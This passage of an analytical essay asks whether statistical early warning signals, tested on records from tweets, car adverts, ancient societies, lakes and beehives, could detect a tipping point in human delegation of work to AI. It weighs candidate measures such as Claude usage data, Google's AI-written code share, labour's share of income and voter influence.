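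In *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity*, Kuehn, Martens and Romero (2014) studied events whose dates everyone knows. They used 476 million tweets sent between June and December 2009 to count how often people used the hashtags for Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas each hour. After removing linear trends, they calculated variance and autocorrelation over 50-hour windows. Both rose before all three holidays.

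They also checked how fast the variance grew. Near a tipping point, theory predicts

variance ∝ (time left)^α

where α (alpha) is −1/2 for a fold and −1 for several other ways of losing stability. For Halloween and Christmas the estimate was close to −1, but for Thanksgiving it did not match either value.

I find this result more useful as a warning about false alarms than as support for the method. Halloween arrives because of the calendar, not because an equilibrium loses its stability. As more people mention it, the daily ups and downs in their tweeting also grow, and a 50-hour window covers only about two days, so both statistics could rise without any slowing. Kuehn and colleagues claim only to have shown that such patterns exist in social media. They leave open whether anyone could detect an event as unpredictable as the Egyptian revolution of 2011.

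### How many warnings would have come in time?

| Study | Record | Changes known in advance | Comparison case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Tipping Points | Market share, 11 years | 4 | United States | Both statistics rose in 3 of 4 markets, but not in the US |
| Boulton and colleagues | Daily advert views, 5.5 years | 0 | None | Both rose |
| Downey and colleagues | Radiocarbon dates, many centuries | 9 | None | Both rose in 7 of 9 regions |
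| Scheffer and colleagues | Yearly tree-felling, 800 years | 5 | None | Both rose before 4 of 5 collapses |
| Spielmann and colleagues | Settlements, about 350 years | 1 | Zuni | Variation in institutions grew only before the collapse |
| Pananos and colleagues | Tweets and searches, several years | 0 | None | Slowing, then a reversal |
| Kuehn and colleagues | Hourly tweets, 7 months | 3 | None | Both rose before all 3 holidays |

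Researchers computed both statistics for the period before 21 changes they already knew about, and both rose in 17 cases. The studies include 22 known changes but only two comparison cases, and one of those, Zuni, was itself a major reorganisation. We therefore know little about how often the statistics rise when no change follows.

The lead times look long, at least for the older cases. The Pueblo signals grew over decades, and the first Paris signal came more than 500 years before the collapse. But the researchers measured each trend up to an end point they already knew. A Pueblo observer halfway through a period would have seen only part of the trend and had to decide how large a rise justified an alarm. To count timely warnings fairly, researchers would have to set that threshold beforehand and apply it to quiet periods too.

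Only Boulton and colleagues made a forecast before its outcome was known, and the second-hand market has not yet switched. So none of these studies has warned of a large social change that then happened. The tests show that the statistics can rise before such changes, but they are far from showing that people could have relied on them.

### Do researchers overuse "social tipping point"?

Some of these cases may not have had a tipping point. Manjana Milkoreit argued in *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023) that researchers risk overusing the term. In the natural sciences, a tipping point implies more than one stable state and feedback that keeps the change going. Studies of society often use the term without showing that these features are present.

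Some clean technology researchers call the steepest point of an S-shaped adoption curve the tipping point. But in the earlier example of a hospital that hands over scans as AI gets cheaper, the curve is steepest in year 10 even though there is no threshold.

Baumgärtner raised a similar objection to the study of car adverts. Boulton and colleagues replied by defining a tipping point more strictly, as the level of adoption at which one more buyer eventually leads most of the others to buy. This is close to the threshold in Granovetter's model of riots, and researchers could in principle test for it. A second referee, Gianluca Grimalda, suggested that the car market might have a range of equilibria, from no electric cars to only electric cars. He thought it would take "a big leap of faith" to predict a switch from a few episodes of slowing.

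In reply, Boulton and colleagues pointed out that steam, electric and petrol cars existed side by side in the early 1900s, until petrol cars took over. They also described a feedback in which drivers want cars they can easily refuel or recharge, and companies build stations for the cars people drive. But they accepted that their data had not firmly established a tipping point, and softened their wording.

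Hodbod and colleagues (2024) tried to make the term more precise by proposing criteria for identifying past social tipping points. Global Tipping Points' *Positive Tipping Points* states that solar and wind power have already passed their tipping points worldwide, and that electric cars have done so in leading markets.

The replies make a tipping point plausible for cars, where two fuel networks compete, but Milkoreit's criticism still applies to much of the evidence. To test for a tipping point in delegation, researchers could check whether AI use in a trade keeps growing after AI's price and capability stop changing. If growth soon stopped, that would suggest a smooth response. Continued growth until nearly everyone used AI would be better evidence of a threshold, though slow adjustment to a single equilibrium could look similar for a while.

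### What delegation shares with these cases

Delegation resembles the car market in several ways. Many separate buyers choose between an old and a new way of doing something, falling prices favour the new one, and wider use may make it more attractive. Delegation also undergoes shocks with known dates, such as price changes and software failures. Scheffer and colleagues think that conformity and reluctance to abandon past investments kept the old order in place in Pueblo societies, and both may keep a hospital relying on its doctors for some time.

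These changes were much slower than delegation to AI. Emission rules for carmakers tightened over many years, and the Pueblo trends took generations to develop. Boulton and colleagues warn that a sudden worldwide ban on petrol cars could leave no time for a signal to appear, and the same may be true of a major AI release.

What the record measured also stayed more stable in the successful cases. Looking at a car advert was much the same act in 2018 and 2023. Using AI at work usually meant asking a chatbot a question in 2023, but in 2026 it can mean giving an agent a task that would take a person all day. The number of AI users could therefore stay steady while delegation increased greatly, and a change in the fluctuations might result from a new product rather than slower recovery.

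The car records also began when the old technology still dominated. Electric cars attracted only 1.3% of used-car advert views over the whole British study. In trades where most people already use AI, the comparable stage may have passed. Researchers might still study trades that have barely started using it, or later steps such as letting AI act without human approval.

At Mesa Verde, stress showed in institutions, while differences in settlement size grew even where society did not break down. This suggests looking at more than how much people use AI. A comparable record for delegation might track how hospitals or courts change their rules on when a person must make the final decision.

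## Which measure of human influence would slow down?

Recovery near a fold usually slows in only one combination of the things people could measure, so records of delegation might not show it. An overloaded fishing boat, for example, rolls more slowly but still pitches from bow to stern almost as quickly as before, so a skipper who timed only the pitching would get no warning.

### The direction that stops recovering

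The model of AI use and skill by Frigerio and colleagues is small enough to show this in full. Let u be a small deviation of the share using AI, x, from its equilibrium, and v a small deviation of average unaided skill, s. With the same values as before, the equations at the upper fold, where x is about 0.052, reduce to

du/dt = −0.049(u + v)

dv/dt = −0.050(u + v)

The rate at which AI use (x) and skill (s) each change depends only on the sum of their deviations from equilibrium. If AI use is 1 point above equilibrium and skill is 1 point below, on scales of 0 to 100, the sum is zero and neither moves back. The extra AI users get less practice, which keeps skill down, and the lower skill keeps AI attractive. This is the slow direction. Since x and s change by equal and opposite amounts along it, a record of either would show the slowing.

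If AI use and skill are both 1 point too high, their recovery time is about 36 days even at the fold, again assuming that an unused skill halves in 50 days. Most real shocks mix the two directions. A free trial that adds 1 point to AI use without changing skill at first would lose about half its effect within a few months. AI use would then stay about half a point higher, with skill half a point lower.

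Suppose a ministry measures how ready its workforce is for new technology by adding AI use and human skill. This index, x + s, is the one combination that recovers at full speed at the fold. Subtracting AI use from skill would isolate the slow direction almost perfectly. Two ministries could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data if one used the sum and the other used the difference.

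The two variables also differ in how early they change. Solving the equations further from the fold gives these recovery times.

| Share using AI | Most of a brief rise in AI use | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9 days | 73 days |
| 1% | 18 days | 77 days |
| 2% | 31 days | 102 days |

AI use slows more than threefold here, while skill slows by only 40%. The early slowing in AI use is weak evidence of a fold, even though its size seems to favour recording AI use. As AI improves, people who try it lose less by continuing, so they give it up more slowly. If lower skill did not make AI more attractive, there would be no fold, but the first column of times would still be 9, 18 and 35 days.

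The payoff from AI-assisted work is a much worse choice. In the model it equals b_a − 0.25x, where b_a, the basic benefit of AI, is the driver. A change in x therefore changes the payoff by only a quarter as much, and the driver changes it too. Between 2% adoption and the fold, the driver raises the payoff by 0.038, while crowding lowers it by 0.008. Suppose software updates also shift the benefit by about 0.01 from week to week, too briefly to affect how many people use AI, while x varies by 1 point. If the weekly autocorrelation of x rose from 0.5 to 0.9, that of the payoff would rise only from 0.03 to 0.05. A large change could be similarly hard to detect in earnings or output per AI user.

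### Good output and misleading averages

Output on routine work can stay high, or even improve, while the ability to solve unfamiliar problems declines. A hospital might notice this decline only when a new scanner or disease arrived. In Battu's model, the same ability also determines how quickly a firm escapes an outdated way of working. The escape rate is roughly proportional to e^(−B/z), where z is the ability and B is the difficulty of the switch. If B is 5, the rate falls about sixfold as ability drops from 0.95 to 0.71. By 0.5, where ability collapses in Battu's example, the rate has fallen more than a hundredfold.

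Asking people about their own skills may not reveal whether they are losing them. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use the AI model Claude, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their records. About 68% said they were learning more with AI, and those who handed over the most work said so about as often as the rest. Anthropic points out that these are self-assessments and do not rule out a loss of skill.

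Test scores avoid that difficulty, but their average can hide the split between experts and dependent users that Frigerio and colleagues describe. When 40% of people use AI and average skill is 0.6, their formula gives a standard deviation in skill of 0.08 if people often switch between AI and unaided work, and 0.42 if they rarely do. A hospital would do better to record how many of its doctors can still read scans safely without AI than to record their average score.

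### Do people take back the tasks they hand over?

For any candidate record, we need to know what level it would return to after a disturbance and what would bring it back. If nothing would bring it back, we can't measure how long recovery takes.

The Economic Index is the most detailed public record of delegation among the candidates here. Anthropic classes a conversation as directive if the user hands Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the directive share on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Collaborative use, in which people learn from Claude or refine work with it, fell from 56% to 47% and then rose to 52% over the same months. It reached 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

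Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to collaborate, so the fall from 39% to 32% may not be a recovery in which people handed over too much and then took some of it back. *Learning curves*, the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), also found that programming was moving from the chat service to the interface that developers use to build Claude into their own software, where AI works with less human involvement.

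Such a move can lower the measured share even if nobody delegates less. Suppose 30 of 100 chat conversations hand over whole tasks. If 20 programming conversations then move to another product, and 15 of them were handovers, the share in chat falls from 30% to 19%. Many new users joining could raise the share without anyone changing their habits, because people who had joined at least six months earlier were much less likely to hand over whole tasks.

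How much people delegate depends heavily on the product they use. When people write a blog post in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its programming agent, the median session that produces a blog post has a single human prompt. Across all kinds of output, Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale of AI autonomy. About two thirds of that difference comes from people delegating more of the same tasks. If people switch products, they do delegate more, but the timing of the change depends largely on when Anthropic releases and promotes its products.

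The first five editions each sampled only one week of conversations, which gives five readings between January 2025 and February 2026. The June edition samples continuously, so researchers can follow use by the hour. But it reports chat and Cowork together, so its figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's online dashboard for the index still gave 26 June as its last update.

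More frequent data include fluctuations that have nothing to do with recovery. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends. On 14 and 15 April, the last two days before US tax returns were due, tax questions were about eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on the 16th. They dropped because the deadline had passed, so the drop doesn't measure how strongly people are drawn back to doing their own taxes.

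A narrower record, of the same people doing the same tasks with the same product, could have a real equilibrium. They may hand over more work until correcting mistakes takes more time than delegating saves. A bad experience would then make them take some tasks back, and researchers could measure how long they stayed cautious. Anthropic could build such a record from its continuous sample, though each new model would interrupt it.

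### Interrupting agents and steering code

Interruptions seem closer to influence, because a person who stops an AI agent changes what happens. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users gave it more freedom but did not intervene much more often.

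A count of interruptions is hard to interpret, though, because it depends on both the agent's error rate and its users' vigilance. Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes in every 100 sessions, and its users catch half of them and so interrupt five times. If a better version makes only four mistakes, equally vigilant users will interrupt twice, and the count will fall by 60%. An employer could measure vigilance separately by planting known errors and recording the proportion that reviewers catch. That proportion might well have an equilibrium, because reviewers who find nothing for months tend to relax, and a missed error that harms a customer makes them careful again.

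The amount of work that agents do also limits how often people can intervene. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If output tripled, reading a week's output would take them a week and a half. People would then have to interrupt less often per hour of agent work, however attentive they were.

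Employees at Anthropic have responded by building tools to monitor their agents. One person's change to such a tool might redirect hundreds of tasks, but a simple count of changes would give it the same weight as fixing a typo.

Figures on computer code illustrate the difference between doing work and directing it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026. Engineers might write more by hand during an outage, but no obvious force would restore an earlier level once the tools worked again. AI's share of new code mainly follows what the tools can do, so the method has no recovery to measure.

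Human developers at Google review the code that AI writes. As long as the company requires this, the share of code that people review will stay near 100%, even if reviewers become careless. The share would drop suddenly if the company changed its rule.

A third, more useful figure is the share of code changes that still need a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that this was about 88%, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People can evidently direct a lot of work that they no longer write. The share might also recover after a fall, if poor unsupervised changes led managers to demand closer control. But one reading cannot show a recovery, and under this definition an engineer who rethinks a design counts the same as one who makes a small contribution.

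### Testing what people can do alone

Unaided skill has the clearest equilibrium, because practice and teaching raise it and disuse lowers it. The best-known public series, the PISA school test, began in 2000 and takes place about every three years, so the data Park and colleagues used contain only about seven mathematics scores per country.

School mathematics also consists largely of familiar kinds of problems. To measure the ability to adapt, Battu suggests testing people without AI after the type of task changes, or timing how long they take to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. Each month, a hospital could give its doctors unusual scans to read without AI. The tests would also give the doctors practice, which would help preserve the skill being measured. Testing a different fifth of the doctors each month would reduce this effect.

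Scores like these would detect the slow direction in Frigerio and colleagues' model. But they would miss a loss of influence that leaves skill intact, for instance if the hospital's managers decided to follow the AI system whenever it disagreed with a doctor.

### Wages and votes

Labour's share of income has a much longer record, with a quarterly series from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that begins in 1947. The long stability that Kulveit and colleagues describe suggests something restores the share when it shifts. When a larger share of a firm's income goes to wages, the firm has more reason to buy machines. When more goes to profits, competitors enter the market and workers can bargain for higher pay.

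AI could weaken that second response by making it easier to replace workers who ask for more. Wages might then take longer to catch up after each rise in profits, which would be evidence of declining human influence in the economy. I think this makes labour's share a better candidate than most measures of AI use, at least in principle.

But labour's share measures who gets paid, and people can be paid for decisions they no longer make, like the judges who sign AI-drafted rulings without reading them. Accounting changes can also move the figure. Suppose wages are 60 out of an output of 100, and statisticians start counting 5 of software spending as investment instead of a business cost. Output becomes 105 and labour's share falls from 60% to 57%, although nobody's pay has changed.

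The measure that best matches the meaning of human influence in government is how closely policy follows what voters want. It also has an obvious restoring force, since a government that ignores voters may lose the next election. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with what the US government did on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. A yearly figure calculated this way would be noisy, because it would rest on only about 80 proposals, and late, because they allowed up to four years for each change to happen.

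When Gilens and Page accounted for the wishes of rich people and organised interests, they found that average citizens had almost no independent effect on US policy. Other political scientists dispute this, partly because average and rich Americans often want the same things. If Gilens and Page are right, average citizens' influence has little room left to fall. Measuring that influence by how closely policy matches public opinion could also overstate it. If AI systems shaped what voters wanted, policy could match public opinion closely while voters had little influence over either.

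| Series | Value | Record | What could push it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks handed to Claude | 32% of chats, November 2025 | 5 one-week samples from January 2025, then continuous sampling | Bad results, if users, tasks and product stay the same |
| Steps approved automatically in Claude Code | About 20% of new users' sessions | One study, February 2026 | Harm from errors that people missed |
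| New Google code written by AI | 75%, 2026 | 3 readings since October 2024 | Nothing obvious |
| Google code changes that a person steers | About 88%, October 2026 | 1 reading | Failures of unsupervised changes |
| Unaided test scores (PISA) | Differs by country | About every 3 years since 2000 | Practice and teaching |
| Labour's share of US income | Roughly 60% over the past century | Quarterly since 1947 | Competition and bargaining |
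| US policy's response to average citizens | Close to zero, though disputed | 1,779 proposals, 1981–2002 | Elections |

### Two records from the same place

Combining these series into one index of human influence would require weights, and the ministry's index of AI use plus skill shows how easily the wrong weights could cancel the signal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* notes that there is no agreed scale for AI's capability or for society's capacity to control it, so one can be subtracted from the other only figuratively.

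Two records from the same place would be more informative. A hospital could track both the share of its scans that AI handles and its doctors' unaided accuracy, and check whether the two move in opposite directions as recovery slows. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, if random shocks affect only AI use, the correlation between AI use and skill is −0.34 at 0.5% adoption, −0.61 at 2%, −0.85 at 4% and −1 at the fold.

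The correlation would also strengthen without a fold, because people who use AI more still practise less. If lower skill did not encourage AI use, the correlation would be −0.57 at 2% adoption, too close to the −0.61 expected when it does to tell the two cases apart. At 4% adoption, it would be −0.68 instead of −0.85, a difference that a hospital might detect if it tested its doctors often enough.

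## Are the records long and steady enough?

Even a record of the right measure can fail to show slowing down, because analysts first have to separate the fluctuations from everything else that changes the numbers. In most of the studies described so far, researchers subtracted a smooth trend (detrending) and computed the variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window. They measured how steadily each statistic rose, often with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the statistic rises at every step. They then compared the rise with results from surrogates, which are artificial records with no threshold ahead. Most of these steps involve a choice, and a poor choice can create a false signal or erase a real one.

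### Trends that are too stiff or too flexible

In the earlier example of a smooth change, AI's share of the hospital's scans follows an S-shaped curve over 20 years, while the fluctuations keep a variance of 4 and a weekly autocorrelation of 0.61. If an analyst subtracts a single straight line from the full 20-year record, some of the drift remains because a straight line can't follow the curve. In year-long windows, the variance then rises from about 5 in year 8 to 29 in year 10, and the autocorrelation rises from 0.69 to 0.95. The analyst would see what looks like strong slowing down, even though the hospital's recovery speed hasn't changed.

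Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, show how often a trend can be mistaken for critical slowing down. They simulated 12 smooth forms of growth and decline, none of which can tip, each with two kinds of noise. Variability and autocorrelation both rose in 11 of the 24 cases, including S-shaped growth with noise of constant size. Both also rose in the raw record of global surface temperature. Every detrending method they tried removed the false signals, but rescaling the data did not.

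Detrending can also remove true signals, as a calculation for the earlier hospital case shows. There the recovery rate really does fall from 0.5 to 0.1 per week, so the variance should rise fivefold and the autocorrelation should reach 0.90. If the analyst subtracts a 13-week moving average, the variance rises by only 55%, and the autocorrelation goes from 0.40 to 0.56. The moving average follows the slow fluctuations, so subtracting it removes them along with the trend. Subtracting a longer average would keep more of the fluctuations, but also more of any bend in the trend.

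### Windows that share their data

A window has to be long enough to contain many fluctuations, but short enough that the record can show a trend from one window to the next. A deeper difficulty is that averaging over a window assumes the system stays much the same within it, although the analyst is looking for evidence that the system is changing (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*).

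The study of car adverts has the weakness of using overlapping windows, which make chance trends look meaningful. The textbook test for Kendall's τ assumes independent values, but overlapping windows share data. With 500 windows, the test would count any τ above about 0.06 as significant. But Boettiger and Hastings show a simulated stable system whose autocorrelation reached a τ of 0.7 by chance. When they generated 500 stable records for each of three cases, the values of τ spread widely instead of clustering around zero.

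Surrogates are meant to solve this, provided they resemble the record in everything except the approaching threshold. Shuffled readings, like those in the study of car adverts, don't resemble it closely enough. Du Plessis and colleagues describe two better methods. One splits the record into waves of different lengths, shifts each wave at random and adds them up again, which preserves the overall autocorrelation. The other reshuffles whole blocks of neighbouring readings. Neither method suits every record; for those with gaps, for example, some researchers prefer surrogates from a simple statistical model in which each value depends on the previous two.

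### Twenty-one years of monthly data

Even with perfect detrending, a short window gives only a rough estimate of the autocorrelation. If φ (phi) is the true value and n the number of readings, then

standard error ≈ √((1 − φ²)/n)

Suppose the autocorrelation of a monthly record rises from 0.5 in one window of n months to 0.7 in a separate, later window of the same length. The standard error of the difference is √((0.75 + 0.51)/n), or √(1.26/n). The difference of 0.2 equals two standard errors when n is 126, so the two windows together take 252 months, or 21 years.

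That is a lenient standard, because if the analyst warns only when the measured difference exceeds two standard errors, sampling error will hide the change about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take a record of about 42 years.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a monthly series on the use of generative AI that began then has about 48 readings. If these are split into two windows of 24 months, the standard error of the difference in autocorrelation is 0.23, which is larger than the difference itself. Autocorrelation would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.9 to stand out. Estimates from short windows also tend to be too low when autocorrelation is high, by roughly (1 + 3φ)/n, where φ is the true autocorrelation and n is the number of readings in the window. A true value of 0.9 would come out at about 0.75 on average, so even a rise that large could go undetected.

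*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* notes that many climate records are too short or have too many gaps for these methods. Yet climate records usually cover far more time than any series on generative AI.

### What daily readings can add

The table shows how far measuring more often can make up for the missing years, using the same change, in which the recovery time grows from about 44 to 85 days.

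| Readings | Autocorrelation before and after | Readings per window | Years for both windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.50 and 0.70 | 126 | 21 |
| Weekly | 0.85 and 0.92 | 361 | 13.8 |
| Daily | 0.977 and 0.988 | 2,293 | 12.6 |

Taking readings weekly instead of monthly shortens the required record by seven years, but taking them daily shortens it by only about one more. Even a continuous record would have to span 12.4 years. If a deviation takes two months to fade, each day's reading is nearly the same as the last, so the analyst needs more separate recoveries rather than more frequent readings.

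Slower systems require even longer records. In Frigerio and colleagues' model of AI use and skill, the recovery time grows from 73 days at 0.5% adoption to 102 days at 2%. Telling these two times apart by two standard errors would take about 34 years of continuous records in each window. At 3% adoption the recovery time reaches 169 days, and telling that apart from 73 days would still take about seven years per window. Both estimates assume that AI stays the same within each window.

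Frequent readings help an analyst average out measurement errors, and they can show the course of a single recovery after a shock with a known date. They also reveal activities that recover within days, and even one year contains many such recoveries. But frequent readings also pick up daily and weekly cycles, which the analyst has to remove without removing the slow fluctuations.

### When the record changes and the hospital does not

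A major model release can move AI's share of the work to a new level within weeks. Suppose one release raises AI's share at the hospital by 5 points halfway through a 100-week window, and the analyst subtracts a smooth trend that doesn't capture the step. The variance in that window is 2.6 times its usual level, and the autocorrelation is 0.83 instead of 0.61. Both return to normal once the window has passed the release. If releases keep coming and their effects grow, both statistics can keep rising without any critical slowing down.

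Changing a measure's definition can distort the record just as much. Suppose the hospital switches from reporting AI's share of the past week's scans to reporting its share over the past four weeks, still with a new figure every week. Successive figures now overlap by three weeks, so the autocorrelation jumps to 0.91 even though nothing in the hospital has changed. That is slightly higher than a fivefold loss of recovery speed would produce.

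Better measurement can also look like slowing down because it raises the measured autocorrelation. If the weekly figure comes from a small sample whose errors add a variance of 4, the measured autocorrelation is 0.30. With a sample four times as large, it rises to 0.49. The measured variance falls at the same time, which should make an analyst suspicious, but larger shocks in the later period could cancel that fall.

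Filling gaps in a record is especially risky. If quarterly readings are unrelated to one another, drawing straight lines between them to get monthly values creates an autocorrelation of 0.84 from one month to the next. This matters for sources that publish occasional snapshots, such as Anthropic's early one-week samples of how people use Claude.

Du Plessis and colleagues warn that combining, smoothing and filling in data can alter the statistics before the analysis begins. They recommend repeating the analysis on every defensible version of the data and reporting how much the results differ. Doing this for delegation would require the companies that hold usage records to publish their old definitions alongside the new ones, or to release the underlying counts.

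### How often does the method catch a collapse?

Boettiger and Hastings tested the method under favourable conditions, using three records that end in a collapse or abrupt shift: a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an Antarctic ice core. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold. They generated 500 artificial records from each model and checked whether they could tell the two sets apart by a rise in variance.

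They also tried comparing the models directly, by asking which of the two made the record more probable.

| Record | Readings | Caught by rising variance | Caught by comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

The percentages are for an alarm threshold that causes false alarms in 5% of stable records. An alarm that went off at random in 5% of records would also catch 5% of collapses, so rising variance was practically useless for the water fleas and the ice core. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 90% of collapses caused false alarms in 81% and 93% of the stable records.

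Comparing models did much better, and it made no errors for the ice core. But the artificial records came from the same two models that the test compared, so one model was always correct, while a real society might fit neither.

The water fleas came from an experiment in which John Drake and Blaine Griffen gradually reduced the food of some populations. Boettiger and colleagues cite it as a case in which the warning signs did appear before the collapse. This doesn't contradict Boettiger and Hastings, because Drake and Griffen could compare starved populations with well-fed ones, while Boettiger and Hastings asked what someone could learn from one of those populations alone. A society monitoring itself is closer to the second situation.

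### Nine lakes and ten beehives

Real ecosystems give a harder test. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) collected long records of plankton from nine lakes, with two communities per lake. Only four of the 18 communities had abrupt changes that looked like critical transitions, meaning jumps between two stable states. They then tested the methods on 44 series from communities that tipped and 242 from communities that did not.

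Many combinations of detrending and removing seasonal cycles were tried, and each method was given the one that worked best on the lakes that tipped. Even so, the usual sliding window on a single series did no better than guessing with monthly data and was right only 29% of the time with yearly data. The best approach, which combined several series and added new readings to a growing window, was right 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but the uncertainty was wide enough that it may have been no better than guessing.

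A classifier called EWSNet, trained on simulated data, did no better overall. One version correctly classified 92% of the monthly series that tipped but only 20% of those that did not, because it labelled most series as tipping. A version with rescaled training data labelled most series as not tipping.

These results may somewhat understate how well the method works. The study used individual types of plankton as indicators for a whole community, and many types may not slow down even when the community does. But a ministry that picked one convenient series on AI use would run the same risk.

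In a test on honey bees, the researchers knew more about the cause of collapse. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten hives in northern Italy. Five were treated against a parasitic mite and survived. The other five went untreated, and four collapsed. Bees keep a healthy hive near 35 °C in summer, so the researchers used hive temperature, recorded every 20 minutes from August to November, as a sign of the colony's strength.

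Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they rose in healthy hives too. The researchers scored each statistic by how well it ranked collapsing hives above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. With the 20-minute readings, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. Average temperature did better, at 0.66. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but watching the hives cool would have been at least as informative as computing the warning statistics.

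The temperature record was probably part of the problem. It sometimes stayed steady while a colony shrank, and its fluctuations were so persistent from the start that autocorrelation had little room to rise. The length of the record also mattered. Proverbio and colleagues simulated colonies whose recovery time grew from about 13 to 18 days as more of their foraging bees died. One year of data at each of ten death rates gave no lasting significant trend, however often they took readings. To find one, they needed about 1,600 days at each rate, or nearly 44 years of data in all.

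### Dates for collapses that cannot happen

Extrapolating a trend in recovery to predict a tipping date requires even more of a record. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested three ways of doing this, including the one Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used for the Atlantic currents. They generated 10,000 records from a system with no tipping point, in which the average drifted and the random shocks became more persistent.

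Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method gave a date for the collapse every time, and extending the autocorrelation gave one in about three quarters of cases. The third method, which allows for persistent shocks, still gave a date about half the time, because random error tilts a flat line downwards as often as upwards. An ordinary significance test would have helped with the third method by showing that the slope was indistinguishable from zero. It would not have helped with the other two, because they had detected a real change in the shocks.

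The predicted dates were also unreliable when a fold really was approaching. More persistent shocks made Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method predict the collapse too early, while measurements that improved over time made it predict too late. With delegation, products, users and measurements all change within a year or two, so a date calculated this way would mean very little.

### From an alarm to a probability

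Tests that start from known collapses show how often a signal came first, but a government needs to know how often a collapse follows a signal. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy, after the courtroom error of treating evidence as proof of guilt because an innocent person would rarely match it.

Publication habits make the track record of early warning signals look even better. *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions* surveyed papers from 2014 to 2017 and found that most reported significant signals and only a few reported negative results. Jäger and Füllsack also suspect that studies that find no signal rarely get published.

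*Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* combined several statistics with data on the organisms' traits. With a strict alarm threshold, the method detected up to 65% of collapses with about 10% false alarms, much better than the results for lakes or hives. Suppose it works equally well for delegation, and a government uses it to monitor 1,000 occupations, 40 of which will tip within five years.

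The alarm sounds for 26 of those 40 occupations and for 96 of the 960 that will not tip. An occupation with an alarm therefore has a 21% chance of tipping (26 of 122), compared with 1.6% for one without.

This is still useful, since the chance was 4% before the alarm. If an intervention always worked, acting on every alarm would be worthwhile as long as saving one occupation was worth more than about five times the cost of one intervention. But if the method were as weak as most of those tested on the lakes, the chance would still be close to 4% after an alarm.

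The calculation needs a starting probability, and nobody knows what share of occupations will tip, or whether any will. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest deriving such probabilities from simulations, past events and expert judgement. For delegation, the simulations rest on assumed feedbacks and there are no confirmed past events, so the starting probability would come mostly from expert judgement. Du Plessis and colleagues also insist on a fixed period, such as the five years used here, because nobody can disprove a forecast that something will tip eventually.

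How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed one. Boettiger and Hastings object to the scientific habit of fixing the false alarm rate at 5%, because it implies that missing a catastrophe is better than raising a false alarm. Paying a few hospitals to keep their doctors practised at working without AI would be cheap enough to justify a sensitive alarm, but a national ban on AI in medicine would need much stronger evidence. Du Plessis and colleagues note that if a measure costs nothing, there is no reason to wait for a warning.

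### What the remedies need

Some of these problems have technical solutions. Smith, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems*, avoid separate detrending by estimating the recovery rate and the moving equilibrium together. For each pair of neighbouring readings, they fit

change per unit of time = −λx + m(t) + noise

where x is the current reading and m(t) describes how the equilibrium moves, for instance as a straight line or a yearly cycle. The readings need not be evenly spaced, so there are no gaps to fill. In simulated data with seasons, this came much closer to the true recovery rate than three common ways of removing the seasons first. When Smith and colleagues applied it to a Greenland ice core, they found inconclusive evidence of slowing before the abrupt warmings of the last glacial period.

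The method requires the analyst to know the shape of m(t). This assumption is reasonable for weekends and school holidays, but much less so for the effect of AI progress, which may come in jumps of unpredictable size. The method also requires the recovery rate to stay nearly constant within each window, and measurement errors to be small compared with real shocks.

Comparing models, as Boettiger and Hastings did, extracts more information from a short record. But the analyst has to write down how the system would behave with and without an approaching fold, and assume that the driver changes steadily. The models of AI use and skill published in 2026 could provide a starting point, but most of their key numbers are assumptions.

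Adding information about traits means finding something that changes before the main record does. In a hospital, this might be how often doctors change the AI system's draft report. The hospital would have to start recording this well before any trouble, and check from other cases whether it does change first.

O'Brien and colleagues ask whether the need for realistic training examples defeats the purpose of a classifier, because a model good enough to generate those examples could probably be used to learn just as much directly. They would prefer ecologists to monitor general measures of stability, which don't depend on a tipping point being near. This approach might also work for delegation to AI, but the measures they recommend for whole communities use many time series at once, and real-time monitoring would need those series to be comparable over time.

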